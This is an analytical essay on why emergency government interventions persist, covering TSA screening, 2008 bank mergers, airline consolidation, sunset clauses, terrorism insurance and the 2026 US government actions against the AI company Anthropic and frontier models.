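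Comparing airports in the same period is fairer. In tests that became public in 2007, federal screeners missed about 75 percent of fake bombs in Los Angeles and 60 percent in Chicago, while private screeners in San Francisco missed about 20 percent. These results favour the contractors but cover only three airports. The TSA, which had an interest in a high estimate of the cost of private screening, put it at 3 percent more than its own in 2011, after earlier putting the difference at 17 percent.

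No terrorist has hijacked an American airliner since 2001, but locked cockpit doors and passengers who would now fight back may explain that just as well as screening does. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2007) estimated that the introduction of baggage screening cut passenger numbers by about 6 percent, a loss of sales for the airlines that does not appear in any budget.

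### Attempts to return screening to private firms

About twenty airports, most of them small, use private screeners under a programme that began in 2004. The TSA chooses and pays the contractors, so an airport that switches saves no money. In 2011 the agency's head stopped expanding the programme, and a year later Congress told the TSA to approve applications unless private screening would harm security or cost more.

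President Trump's 2027 budget proposal called for private companies to do more airport screening (Skores and Luhby, 2026, *TSA security to be privatized at Tampa International Airport*). In May 2026 the TSA launched Gold+, which would have let contractors run wider security operations and supply some of the technology under federal supervision. Tampa and Charleston joined, and Des Moines considered it.

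The plan lasted three months. The American Federation of Government Employees, which represents about 47,000 TSA officers, campaigned against it and sued for records of how the agency had designed it. On 24 August Tampa withdrew, and hours later the TSA dropped Gold+ before any airport had switched (Vasile, 2026, *TSA Scraps 'Gold+'*). The agency promised an "evolved" version of the older programme but has not explained what that means. Gold+ failed even though supporters of contractors had a good argument from the 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025, when federal screeners worked without pay while private firms could keep paying theirs.

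### Applying the persistence checklist

Neither the Dodd-Frank Act nor the law that created the TSA has an expiry date, so both cases do well on the checklist's question about legal basis. The answers to the other questions differ between the two cases.

The TSA has a large, unionised staff, and the airlines no longer pay for or run screening. Both groups are organised and benefit from the agency, while passengers pay for it in small amounts included in the ticket price. According to the checklist, such an agency will survive, and the TSA has.

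The bank rules have weaker defenders because their beneficiaries are scattered and their opponents are organised. The checklist covers how visible a cost is, but here it also matters who sees it. Voters do not notice capital requirements, which should protect the rules, but bank investors, who have lobbyists, notice them immediately.

Who administers each rule helps explain which parts of the Dodd-Frank regime have weakened. The Federal Reserve runs the stress tests with a permanent staff and pays for them without asking Congress for money. The oversight council is a committee whose members all have other jobs, and its most important power has gone unused for years. This explanation is incomplete, however, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had its own staff and funding that did not depend on annual votes in Congress, and an administration that wanted to shrink it targeted both.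 An agency can also be easier to remove than its laws, as when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission but kept its tasks.

The checklist omits performance, and the TSA's record suggests that performance may matter less than it should. Failed tests embarrassed the agency but did not threaten its existence. Politicians had a reason to keep it, since anyone who returned screening to contractors would be blamed for the next attack, but if they left the TSA in place they could blame the agency.

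## Mergers and market concentration after a rescue

A rescue can leave an industry with fewer, larger firms. Officials may get a strong firm to take over a failing one. Aid may help the firms that receive it win business from their competitors. The rules that follow a crisis may also discourage newcomers, so nobody replaces the firms that disappear. American banking and aviation both became more concentrated around the time of their rescues, but they had been consolidating for decades, so the rescues may have contributed less than they appear to.

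### The bank mergers of 2008

JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, with the help of a $29 billion loan from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to the FDIC. In September JPMorgan bought Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail. Bank of America, which had just acquired the mortgage lender Countrywide, agreed that month to buy the investment bank Merrill Lynch. Wells Fargo agreed to buy Wachovia in October. *The big four banks* (Baily, Bekker and Holmes, 2015) reports the size of the firms' assets before and after these deals.

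| Buyer | Assets before, $ billion | Firms bought, with their assets | Assets after, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 1,562 | Bear Stearns (289), Washington Mutual (264) | 2,175 |
| Bank of America | 1,716 | Countrywide (172), Merrill Lynch (668) | 2,322 |
| Wells Fargo | 575 | Wachovia (707) | 1,310 |

The government's role in these deals varied. Washington Mutual was close to an ordinary failure, because the FDIC took over the bank and sold it at no cost to the deposit insurance fund. Merrill Lynch and Bank of America negotiated their own merger. When Merrill's losses grew and Bank of America considered withdrawing, officials pressed it to complete the deal and then invested another $20 billion of TARP money in it.

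Citigroup almost bought Wachovia. The FDIC's *Use of Systemic Risk Exceptions for Individual Institutions during the Financial Crisis* describes how depositors withdrew $5.7 billion on Friday 26 September, and how Wachovia warned that it could not pay its creditors on Monday. Citigroup offered to buy it if the FDIC would cover any losses beyond the first $42 billion on a $312 billion pool of Wachovia's assets. Wells Fargo asked for protection on a smaller pool of $127 billion, but it would bear only the first $2 billion of losses and a fifth of the losses after that, until the FDIC had paid $20 billion. The FDIC chose Citigroup because it expected that offer to cost it nothing and Wells Fargo's to cost it at least $5.6 billion.

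The next day the tax authorities greatly eased the limits on how a buyer could write off an acquired bank's losses. Two days after that, Wells Fargo offered a higher price without asking for FDIC money, and Wachovia accepted. The tax change still cost the public money by reducing what banks paid the Treasury, but that cost never appeared in the FDIC's accounts. In 2009 Congress withdrew the concession for later deals. Members of the official inquiry into the crisis questioned both the tax change and the practice of letting an even bigger company absorb a troubled one, according to American Banker's *FCIC Challenges Official View of Wachovia's Downfall, Aftermath*.

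Officials had little choice of buyer because few firms could take on $700 billion of assets over a weekend. The officials who broke Alcoa's monopoly after the Second World War were in a much stronger position, since the government owned the smelters and had time to look for newcomers.

U.S. law generally forbids a bank from growing by merger beyond 10 percent of the country's deposits, but it exempts purchases of failing banks. JPMorgan was already over the limit in May 2023 when it bought First Republic from the FDIC.

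### How far the mergers raised concentration

The four largest banks held 11.2 percent of the industry's assets in 1984 and 39.5 percent at the end of 2007, according to the FDIC. Most of the growth in concentration therefore came before the crisis. Baily and colleagues attribute it mainly to a 1994 law that let banks expand across state lines and a 1999 law that let them combine with securities firms and insurers.

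FDIC figures for June 2008 give a rough idea of how much the emergency mergers increased concentration. The four largest groups had $5,232 billion of bank assets. Wells Fargo was fifth with $558 billion and Washington Mutual sixth with $307 billion. After Wells Fargo absorbed Wachovia and JPMorgan absorbed Washington Mutual, the top four had $6,097 billion, about a sixth more. If total industry assets had not changed, their share would have risen from about 39.5 to 46 percent. These figures leave out Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch because they were not banks, although their sale removed two of the five big independent investment banks.

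The share held by today's four largest banks did not keep rising. On Baily and colleagues' measure, which covers whole banking groups and gives higher figures, it was 52.5 percent in 2008 and 51.2 percent in 2014. Lending was a partial exception, since the five largest banks made 42 percent of bank loans in 2013, up from 38 percent before the crisis, according to Fortune's *By every measure the big banks are bigger* (2013). A rougher count in dd4all's *US Banking Concentration*, a data project that uses FDIC reports, puts the top four at 39 percent of assets at the end of 2025. It includes only each group's main bank, so it slightly understates the groups' size, but it suggests that most of the 2008 jump had been reversed. Extra capital requirements for the biggest banks probably helped, because they make growth more expensive.

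### Whether aid helped banks win business

Berger and Roman (2013), in *Did TARP banks get competitive advantages?*, used quarterly data on 7,323 banks from 2005 to 2012 to compare banks that received TARP capital with banks that did not, before and after the programme began. If the recipients' local market share rose by more than the other banks' share, Berger and Roman counted the difference as the effect of the aid.

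The recipients' local market share rose by 0.45 percentage points relative to other banks, a gain of about 9 percent on the average share of 4.9 percent. The effect on pricing power was much larger. Berger and Roman measured it with the Lerner index, the fraction of a firm's price that exceeds the cost of supplying one more unit. The average bank kept about 5 cents of each dollar it charged, and the aid added nearly 4 cents, mostly because recipients paid less for deposits and other funding. Depositors and lenders seem to have thought these banks were safer.

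The Treasury preferred healthy banks, which might have done well without help. To account for this, Berger and Roman matched each recipient with similar banks that got no aid. They also used political connections, such as a local representative on a House finance subcommittee, to isolate aid that had little to do with a bank's strength. The results mostly held, but in several tests only for banks that repaid in 2009 or 2010, which made up less than 2 percent of the sample. Early repayment is itself a sign of strength. Berger and Roman tried to correct for this partly by using economic growth in a bank's home states, but that growth could have raised the bank's profits directly. Fujiyama (2016), in *Did TARP Banks Get Competitive Advantages?*, was impressed by the robustness tests but wanted more direct evidence of how the aid worked.

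*Did TARP Distort Competition Among Sound Banks?* compares banks that received no aid. Those that seemed more likely to be rescued charged more for loans and paid depositors a lower risk premium. But their loans and deposits grew no faster than other banks' did, so there is no sign that they took customers from their rivals. Both studies find that the expectation of safety made banks more profitable. The evidence that it made them bigger is weaker, and a gain of half a percentage point in local markets could not have reshaped the industry.

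### Why so few people start banks

Investors founded an average of 185 American banks a year from 1960 to 2006, but fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024, according to *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026). Banks have always disappeared through mergers, but new banks used to replace some of them. *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry* (McCord and Prescott, 2014) found that banks left the industry at about the usual rate between 2007 and 2013, despite the crisis. The number of banks still fell by 14 percent, and the lack of entry accounted for about two-thirds of the fall. Only 4,336 banks remained by the end of 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Banking Analytics* (2026).

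Many bankers blamed the new rules. In 2009 the FDIC began requiring new banks to keep to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three. Regulators had once accepted as little as $10 million in starting capital, but after the crisis they typically wanted at least $20 million, according to Seay and Mangulabnan (2026) of S&P Global. Complying with any rule also costs a bank with ten employees more, relative to its size, than one with 200,000.

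Low interest rates could have had the same effect. A new bank has no old loans still earning higher rates, and it keeps much of its money in short-term assets until it finds borrowers. Such a bank could earn little once the Federal Reserve cut its rate to nearly zero. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, found a correlation of 0.92 between new banks' interest margins and the Federal Reserve's rate, compared with 0.27 for large banks.

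Adams and Gramlich then estimated how many banks would open under different conditions, using county data on incomes, population, credit and interest rates. Their model predicted 136 new banks under the conditions of 2006. With the weak economy and low rates of 2013, but no change in regulation, it predicted 34, a fall of 75 percent. With the healthy economy of 2006 and whatever else changed after 2010, it predicted about nine, a fall of 94 percent. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because either cause could deter the same investor. The second figure includes the effect of anything else that changed along with the rules, such as investors' view of risk, so regulation alone could explain anything from none of the decline to almost all of it.

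Later events did not support either explanation. Only nine banks opened in 2023, even though the Federal Reserve's rate went above 5 percent that year. The FDIC had restored the three-year period in 2016, also with no visible effect.

Jones and colleagues think technology is the main cause of the decline in new banks. Online banking lets a large bank serve a town where it has no branch, which leaves less reason to start a local one. In their model, a substantial cut in both regulation and starting capital would add at most 13 new banks a year. But they measure technology by total investment in information technology, which has risen for decades, so it may reflect anything else that rose with it. They measure regulation partly by the number of pages in the Federal Register, which covers every industry. The model is therefore stronger evidence that entry was declining anyway than that the rules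 were harmless. Each recovery in new charters since 1983 had peaked lower than the one before.

Applications for national bank charters rose sharply after a change of regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which issues the charters, received one application in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 22 by early August 2026, according to its *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026). Its head, Jonathan Gould, said in an OCC (2026) announcement that earlier regulators had signalled to applicants that they "need not apply". The quick rise suggests that official attitudes had discouraged applicants. But digital-asset firms led the surge, and interest in ordinary community banks was far weaker, as Bank Director's *Applicants race to secure national bank charters* reports. Only four community banks opened in the first half of 2026. Friendlier regulators seem to attract new kinds of firm more easily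 than they attract new community banks.

### The airlines after 2001

The Justice Department counted nine major American airlines in 2005. By the end of 2013 there were four, which together with their regional partners carried more than 80 percent of domestic traffic.

| Year completed | Merger |
|---|---|
| 2005 | US Airways and America West |
| 2008 | Delta and Northwest |
| 2010 | United and Continental |
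| 2011 | Southwest and AirTran |
| 2013 | American and US Airways |

Most of these airlines had been through bankruptcy since 2001. Chapter 11 let them cut wages, cancel aircraft leases and, in some cases, hand their pension obligations to a federal insurer. They came out with lower costs and less debt, which made them easier to merge.

The loan guarantee program of 2001 helped some airlines but not United. The Air Transportation Stabilization Board refused the airline a $1.8 billion guarantee on 4 December 2002 because it did not believe United's business plan. United filed for bankruptcy five days later. It was still flying when the board gave its final refusal in 2004, and it left bankruptcy in 2006 with private loans. US Airways did get a guarantee, but it went bankrupt again in 2004 and then merged. United and US Airways both ended up as parts of larger carriers.

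The guarantees may even have kept some competitors in business longer. Frontier, a low-cost airline, received one and remained independent of the big four. ATA and Aloha also received guarantees but closed in 2008. America West is the clearest case of aid that led to concentration. It survived with a guarantee and took over US Airways, and its managers went on to run American after US Airways and American merged in 2013.

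### Whether deregulation would have done the same

Until 1978 a federal board decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. Congress then let airlines choose for themselves, and many built networks around hubs, where passengers change planes. An airline with flights from its hub to 20 cities can sell tickets between 210 pairs of cities, counting the hub itself. With 30 cities it can serve 465 pairs. Because ten more routes more than double the number of pairs, the airline has good reason to buy a rival that already flies them.

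Deregulation first brought in new airlines, but a wave of mergers followed in the 1980s. Airlines were trying to merge again shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and the rescue that followed. American bought the bankrupt TWA in April 2001. United had agreed to buy US Airways in 2000 but gave up in July 2001, when the Justice Department said it would sue to stop the deal.

Europe's traditional airlines also consolidated after the September 11 attacks, with much less aid than American airlines received. The European Union had finished opening its airline market in 1997, and after the attacks the European Commission allowed governments to compensate airlines only for the four days when American airspace was closed. Belgium's Sabena and Switzerland's Swissair collapsed within months. Air France combined with KLM in 2004, Lufthansa took over Swissair's successor in 2005, and British Airways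 merged with Iberia in 2011. Low-cost airlines such as Ryanair remained stronger in Europe than in the United States, so the European market stayed less concentrated.

The biggest US airline mergers all came between 2008 and 2013, probably because of high fuel prices, the recession, recent bankruptcies and a more permissive Justice Department. Deregulation does not explain the timing. The department approved Delta's purchase of Northwest without conditions. In 2013 it sued to stop American Airlines' merger with US Airways, but settled for the transfer of some take-off slots and gates to other carriers. A stricter policy does not guarantee more competitors. In January 2024 a judge blocked JetBlue's purchase of Spirit to protect passengers who relied on low fares, and Spirit closed two years later.

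### How much to attribute to the rescues

The emergency bank mergers added perhaps six or seven percentage points to the top four banks' share, which had already risen by 28 points over the previous 23 years. That is about a fifth of the total rise, and part of it came from Washington Mutual, which some large bank would probably have bought anyway. The increase from the mergers also seems to have faded. The Treasury's capital made some banks more profitable but contributed little to concentration. The post-crisis rules may have had a more lasting effect by keeping newcomers out, although nobody has separated their effect from those of technology and the long decline in entry.

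The rescues explain very little of the concentration among airlines. The 2001 aid was small next to the losses that drove the mergers, and without it the number of airlines would probably have fallen sooner. The 2020 rescue came after the four largest airlines had formed, but it protected their position, since a large carrier in bankruptcy might have had to sell planes, gates and routes to smaller rivals.

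## Expiry dates and exit terms

A merger can't carry an end date, but most other emergency measures can, and many do. The dates have had uneven effects. Congress let the Treasury's power to buy bank assets run out in October 2010, two years after creating it, but presidents have renewed the national emergency of September 2001 every year since. Whether a measure ends seems to depend less on the date than on who still needs the measure at that point.

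### Three ways to write an ending

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless somebody renews it. An exit condition ends an intervention when a measurable event happens, such as the repayment of the last loan, however long that takes. A government can also charge firms a rising price for support until they choose to leave.

The TARP law contains a good exit condition. It created a special inspector general whose office would close once the Treasury had disposed of its last TARP asset, which anyone could check. Other conditions depend on an official's word. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) quotes two pandemic laws, one with a provision that lasted "during the national emergency" and one with a provision that stopped on 30 September 2020. The president could prolong the first provision by renewing the emergency. The paper also describes the conditional sunset,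 under which a law lapses unless an evaluation finds that it has worked, though legislators rarely use it.

The dividend on the banks' preferred shares rose from 5 percent to 9 percent after five years. A bank that could have raised the same capital from private investors at 7 percent had a reason to keep the government's money for five years and then repay it. But a weak bank that would have had to pay investors 12 percent had no reason to repay even at the higher rate, which is partly why the Treasury ended up auctioning its shares in small banks.

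The price of emergency support need not rise over time if it starts high enough. In late 2008 the Federal Reserve began buying companies' three-month debt at up to three percentage points above a benchmark rate, a price that was attractive in a panic but expensive in normal times. It held about $350 billion of this debt in January 2009. By the time the programme closed a year later, nearly all the companies had gone back to private lenders.

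### Bank assets and airline loans

The TARP law let the Treasury buy assets until 31 December 2009 and let its secretary extend that power once, to 3 October 2010 at the latest. Timothy Geithner, then secretary, did so. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act cut the programme's limit from about $700 billion to $475 billion and barred new schemes. By October the largest banks had repaid, and few firms wanted more help on TARP's terms. Renewal would also have required members of Congress to vote for an unpopular bailout a month before an election.

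The expiry stopped new commitments, but the Treasury could still pay out what it had already promised, and it paid homeowner relief for another 13 years. In December 2015 Congress even let it commit up to $2 billion more to a fund for struggling homeowners, but the Treasury never resumed buying bank shares.

The airline loan board of 2001 also had an early deadline for applications, 28 June 2002, and a later one for repayment, which was due within seven years. The board kept deciding pending applications until 2004. After that it only managed existing loans, and it had less to do as airlines repaid them. Once an airline had repaid, it had no reason to defend the board, especially if the government held warrants on its shares.

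### Terrorism insurance

The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers more than any previous event. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, announced that they would exclude terrorism from new policies. Property owners feared that banks would not lend on uninsured buildings. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which was to last three years. It required commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised that the Treasury would pay part of their losses.

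| Law | Runs to the end of | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2005 | Treasury pays 90 percent of losses above each insurer's deductible |
| 2005 | 2007 | Higher deductibles; Treasury pays only if the industry's losses pass a minimum |
| 2007 | 2014 | Attacks by domestic groups also covered |
| 2015 | 2020 | Treasury's share falls in steps to 80 percent; the minimum rises to $200 million |
| 2019 | 2027 | Little except the date |
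| House bill, 2026 | 2034 | Smallest attack that can qualify rises from $5 million to $10 million in losses, from 2029 |

The renewals have moved much of the risk back to insurers. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums suffers a $700 million loss in a large attack. In 2003 its deductible would have been 7 percent of premiums, or $70 million. The Treasury would have paid 90 percent of the remaining $630 million, and the insurer would have lost $133 million. By 2026 the deductible was 20 percent, or $200 million, and the Treasury would pay 80 percent of the remaining $500 million, so the insurer would lose $300 million.

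In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 for the latest extension, according to *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026) in Roundtable Weekly, a property industry group's newsletter. The central clause of the House bill, the *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), replaces "2027" with "2034". In July the bill was awaiting Senate action, and a Senate bill with sponsors from both parties, the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*, proposed the same date.

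The terrorism risk insurance programme has never paid a claim, as its sponsor points out in *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026). This makes renewal easy, because the programme appears to have cost nothing so far, but it also means nobody has seen whether it works in an attack.

### The emergency of September 2001

Three days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency, which widened his power to call up troops. A second order later that month let the government impose financial sanctions on people and groups it linked to terrorism. Such an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it in the preceding 90 days, as Trump (2025) noted in a message to Congress about the second order.

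Every president since has published the notice. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, calls the latest explanation "curt". The latest notice gave the same reason as the previous year's, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (Federal Register, 2025), which said that "the terrorist threat continues".

This expiry date is weak because the president, who holds the powers, can also renew them without a vote in Congress. Congress can end an emergency by passing a resolution, as it did for COVID-19 in April 2023, but the president can veto it, so opponents may need two-thirds of both houses. The emergency has also become part of the basis for sanctions and military deployments that no president would want to rebuild from nothing. It fits Higgs's ratchet better than almost any other measure taken after the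 attacks.

### Gersen's case for temporary laws and Kysar's reply

In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that governments should normally respond to a newly recognised danger with a law that expires. A temporary law and a permanent one differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing. That difference is large because passing a law is much harder than blocking one.

His main argument is that an expiry date lets Congress act at once but makes it reconsider when it knows more and fear has subsided. Officials know least about a new danger just after it appears, when the public is also most frightened. Lobbyists have more reason to be honest if they must come back in three years. A temporary law also gives Congress more control over the agencies that run it, although it lets a later majority reopen the original bargain.

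Gersen tests this on terrorism insurance and admits the results are mixed. The law took more than a year to pass, and by then the reinsurance market had partly recovered. Insurers told Congress that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable, though they had sought similar federal help with natural disasters for years. The prospect of having to return to Congress for a renewal did not make them more candid. Gersen also warns that firms may behave differently under a law they expect to end, which would mislead legislators about how a permanent one would work.

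Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that expiry dates help politicians raise money, because groups that benefit from a law must lobby and donate again whenever it is about to lapse. Her evidence comes from tax law, where 18 provisions were due to expire in 1990 and 69 in 2010. She also doubts that legislators use the information that emerges while a law is in force, and notes that firms cannot plan around a law that may lapse. She therefore favors lasting laws as the default, though less strongly in emergencies.

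Gersen had anticipated part of this objection. Lobbyists should pay less for a short-lived law. If a law is worth $100 million a year to an industry, and the industry values each year at 95 percent of the one before, a permanent law is worth $2 billion today and a three-year law is worth $285 million. An industry that paid full value at every renewal would pay no more in present value than one that bought the permanent law at the start.

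But an industry is unlikely to pay $2 billion at the start, partly because the politicians who collect the money cannot bind their successors. Once the industry has a permanent law, it needs to spend little to keep it. Kysar's objection therefore seems right for laws with rich beneficiaries and routine renewals. It is weaker when a law burdens the industry, because the law's defenders then have to get it renewed. Coffee's account of bank regulation suggests that they would often fail.

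### How often expiry dates take effect

Gersen found no comprehensive count of how many temporary laws end on time. In his examples, Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring, but let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. He concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm.

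In a study summarised by Underhill and Ayres, Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel examined 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Bills with a time limit passed 13 percent of the time, against 5 percent for the others. Some of that gap may reflect the kinds of bill that get time limits, such as those that fund existing programmes. In their own study, Underhill and Ayres asked 1,639 American adults about invented health laws with and without an expiry clause. The clause did not raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones.

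In the late 1970s and early 1980s, about 36 American states adopted regular reviews under which an agency would close unless the legislature renewed it. By 1990, twelve had stopped the reviews because they were expensive, attracted lobbyists and closed fewer agencies than expected. Where reviews continue, their main effect may be to give legislators more influence over agencies rather than to close them. A study described in the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* treats the threat of expiry as a way for legislators to bargain with agencies that the governor would otherwise influence more.

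In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarises a 2025 study of US states that he wrote with a co-author. Reviews of agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, though the gains varied widely from state to state. The reviews worked best where the threat of closure was credible and renewal required a real decision. Otherwise, expiry dates became "symbolic deadlines", a term that also fits most of the Defense Production Act's expiry dates.

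### Why some endings held

Two insurance programmes created after the 2001 attacks expired in December 2014. Private insurers had cancelled most of the airlines' cover for damage that war or terrorism might do to people and property on the ground, so the Federal Aviation Administration sold the airlines replacement cover. Congress extended that programme repeatedly, then let it lapse on 11 December. The other programme, terrorism insurance for buildings, lapsed on 31 December after one senator blocked its renewal at the end of the session. Congress revived it within 12 days, by 416 votes to 5 in the House and 93 to 4 in the Senate.

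The airlines no longer needed federal cover by then, because private insurers were selling it again. European governments had withdrawn theirs in 2002. Property owners and their lenders were far more numerous, had interests in every congressional district and said that they could not buy enough private cover. Airlines also paid a premium for federal cover, whereas insurers pay nothing in advance for the Treasury's backing of property cover. Gersen raises the possibility that such cheap protection keeps private reinsurers away. If so, the programme has helped to create the need that justifies each renewal.

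Congress extended two temporary guarantees from 2008 but made only one permanent. The TARP law raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 until the end of 2009. Congress extended the higher limit to 2013 and then made it permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act. The FDIC had separately provided unlimited insurance for the accounts businesses use for payroll, and Congress continued that coverage until the end of 2012. Small banks lobbied hard to keep it, but their supporters in the Senate won only 50 of the 60 votes they needed after opponents invoked a budget rule.

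Banks wanted both guarantees, so organised beneficiaries cannot explain why only one became permanent. The higher limit was made permanent by one clause in a very long law, after millions of households had got used to it. Extending the unlimited cover required a separate vote, and the main issue was its cost to the public accounts. The checklist covers whether a measure's legal basis expires, but it should also cover whether supporters can attach the renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass.

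Interventions ended most firmly when the money was repaid, because afterwards no one was left wanting more of it. Repayment cannot end a guarantee in this way, since there is nothing to repay unless the guarantee is called, which may be why so many of the renewed measures are forms of insurance.

A temporary agency created only to wind down a rescue can also help the state exit. In 1989 Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation to sell the assets of hundreds of failed savings banks, and gave it until the end of 1996 to finish. Congress later moved the deadline up, and the corporation closed at the end of 1995 and passed its remaining work to the FDIC. Unlike Fannie Mae's conservator, the corporation had a deadline, so its staff knew from the start that their jobs were temporary. The number of unsold buildings and loans showed how much work was left.

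## Emergency measures on AI models in 2026

The US government used emergency powers on AI companies several times in 2026, although none was failing. It wanted to control who could use their frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time, and on what terms. The measures were therefore closer to mobilisation than to rescue. One also took products off the market, which none of the six forms of intervention quite covers. The nearest precedent is the War Production Board's halt to civilian car production in 1942.

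### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI.

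*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which lets the Pentagon shut out a supplier, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat implied that the company endangered national security, while the second implied that it was essential to it.

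The Defense Production Act might not have given Hegseth what he wanted. The Pentagon already had Claude, so it needed different terms rather than priority over other customers. The rules on priority orders let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Pentagon could have replied that the policy was not fixed, because Anthropic had already relaxed it for the military. Nobody tested either argument, because Hegseth carried out his other threat instead.

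More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. At least eight civilian agencies cut Anthropic off, including FHFA, Fannie Mae's conservator. Within hours, its rival OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, the official who had written the justification for it emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

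### Two statutes and two opposite rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and challenges to them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

The California case concerned section 3252 of the law on military procurement. Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" a system. Anthropic had shown that it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any similar AI model. Lin rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his powers,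 and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed the financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

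The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 act covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system to "deny" its use. The majority read these words as neutral, so a supplier could qualify by openly enforcing its contract. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress meant saboteurs who work by deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the majority's reading exposes any contractor with restrictive licence terms. CCIA, a technology industry group, filed a brief for Anthropic, but the warning seems fair because most software licences restrict use in some way, and the majority's definition does not clearly separate ordinary restrictions from dangerous ones.

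On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court has overturned three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree to the rehearing. Until then, the Pentagon can use the 2018 act to keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling stops it from enforcing the wider boycott.

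### Executive Order 14409

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company at first offered it only to selected organisations. The announcement led the White House to prepare an order on frontier models and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June.

The order provides for a three-step review in which the government examines a model before the public can use it.

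1. The director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

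The 30 days end when the partners get access, so a developer that handed over a model on 1 September could share it with partners by 1 October. The order does not limit how long the partners' stage can last before public release. According to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, the White House had rejected a May draft that allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. The order cites no particular statute and relies on the president's general authority, which lets him direct his own agencies but not private companies.

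The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers may decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that the order provides no new money. The order also has no expiry date, although a president can cancel it at any time. Trump cancelled President Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office.

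### The export-control directive of 12 June

Ten days after the order, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards for general use, while only a limited group of customers could use Mythos 5. The suspension applied to all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no advance notice and switched off both models for all customers that day.

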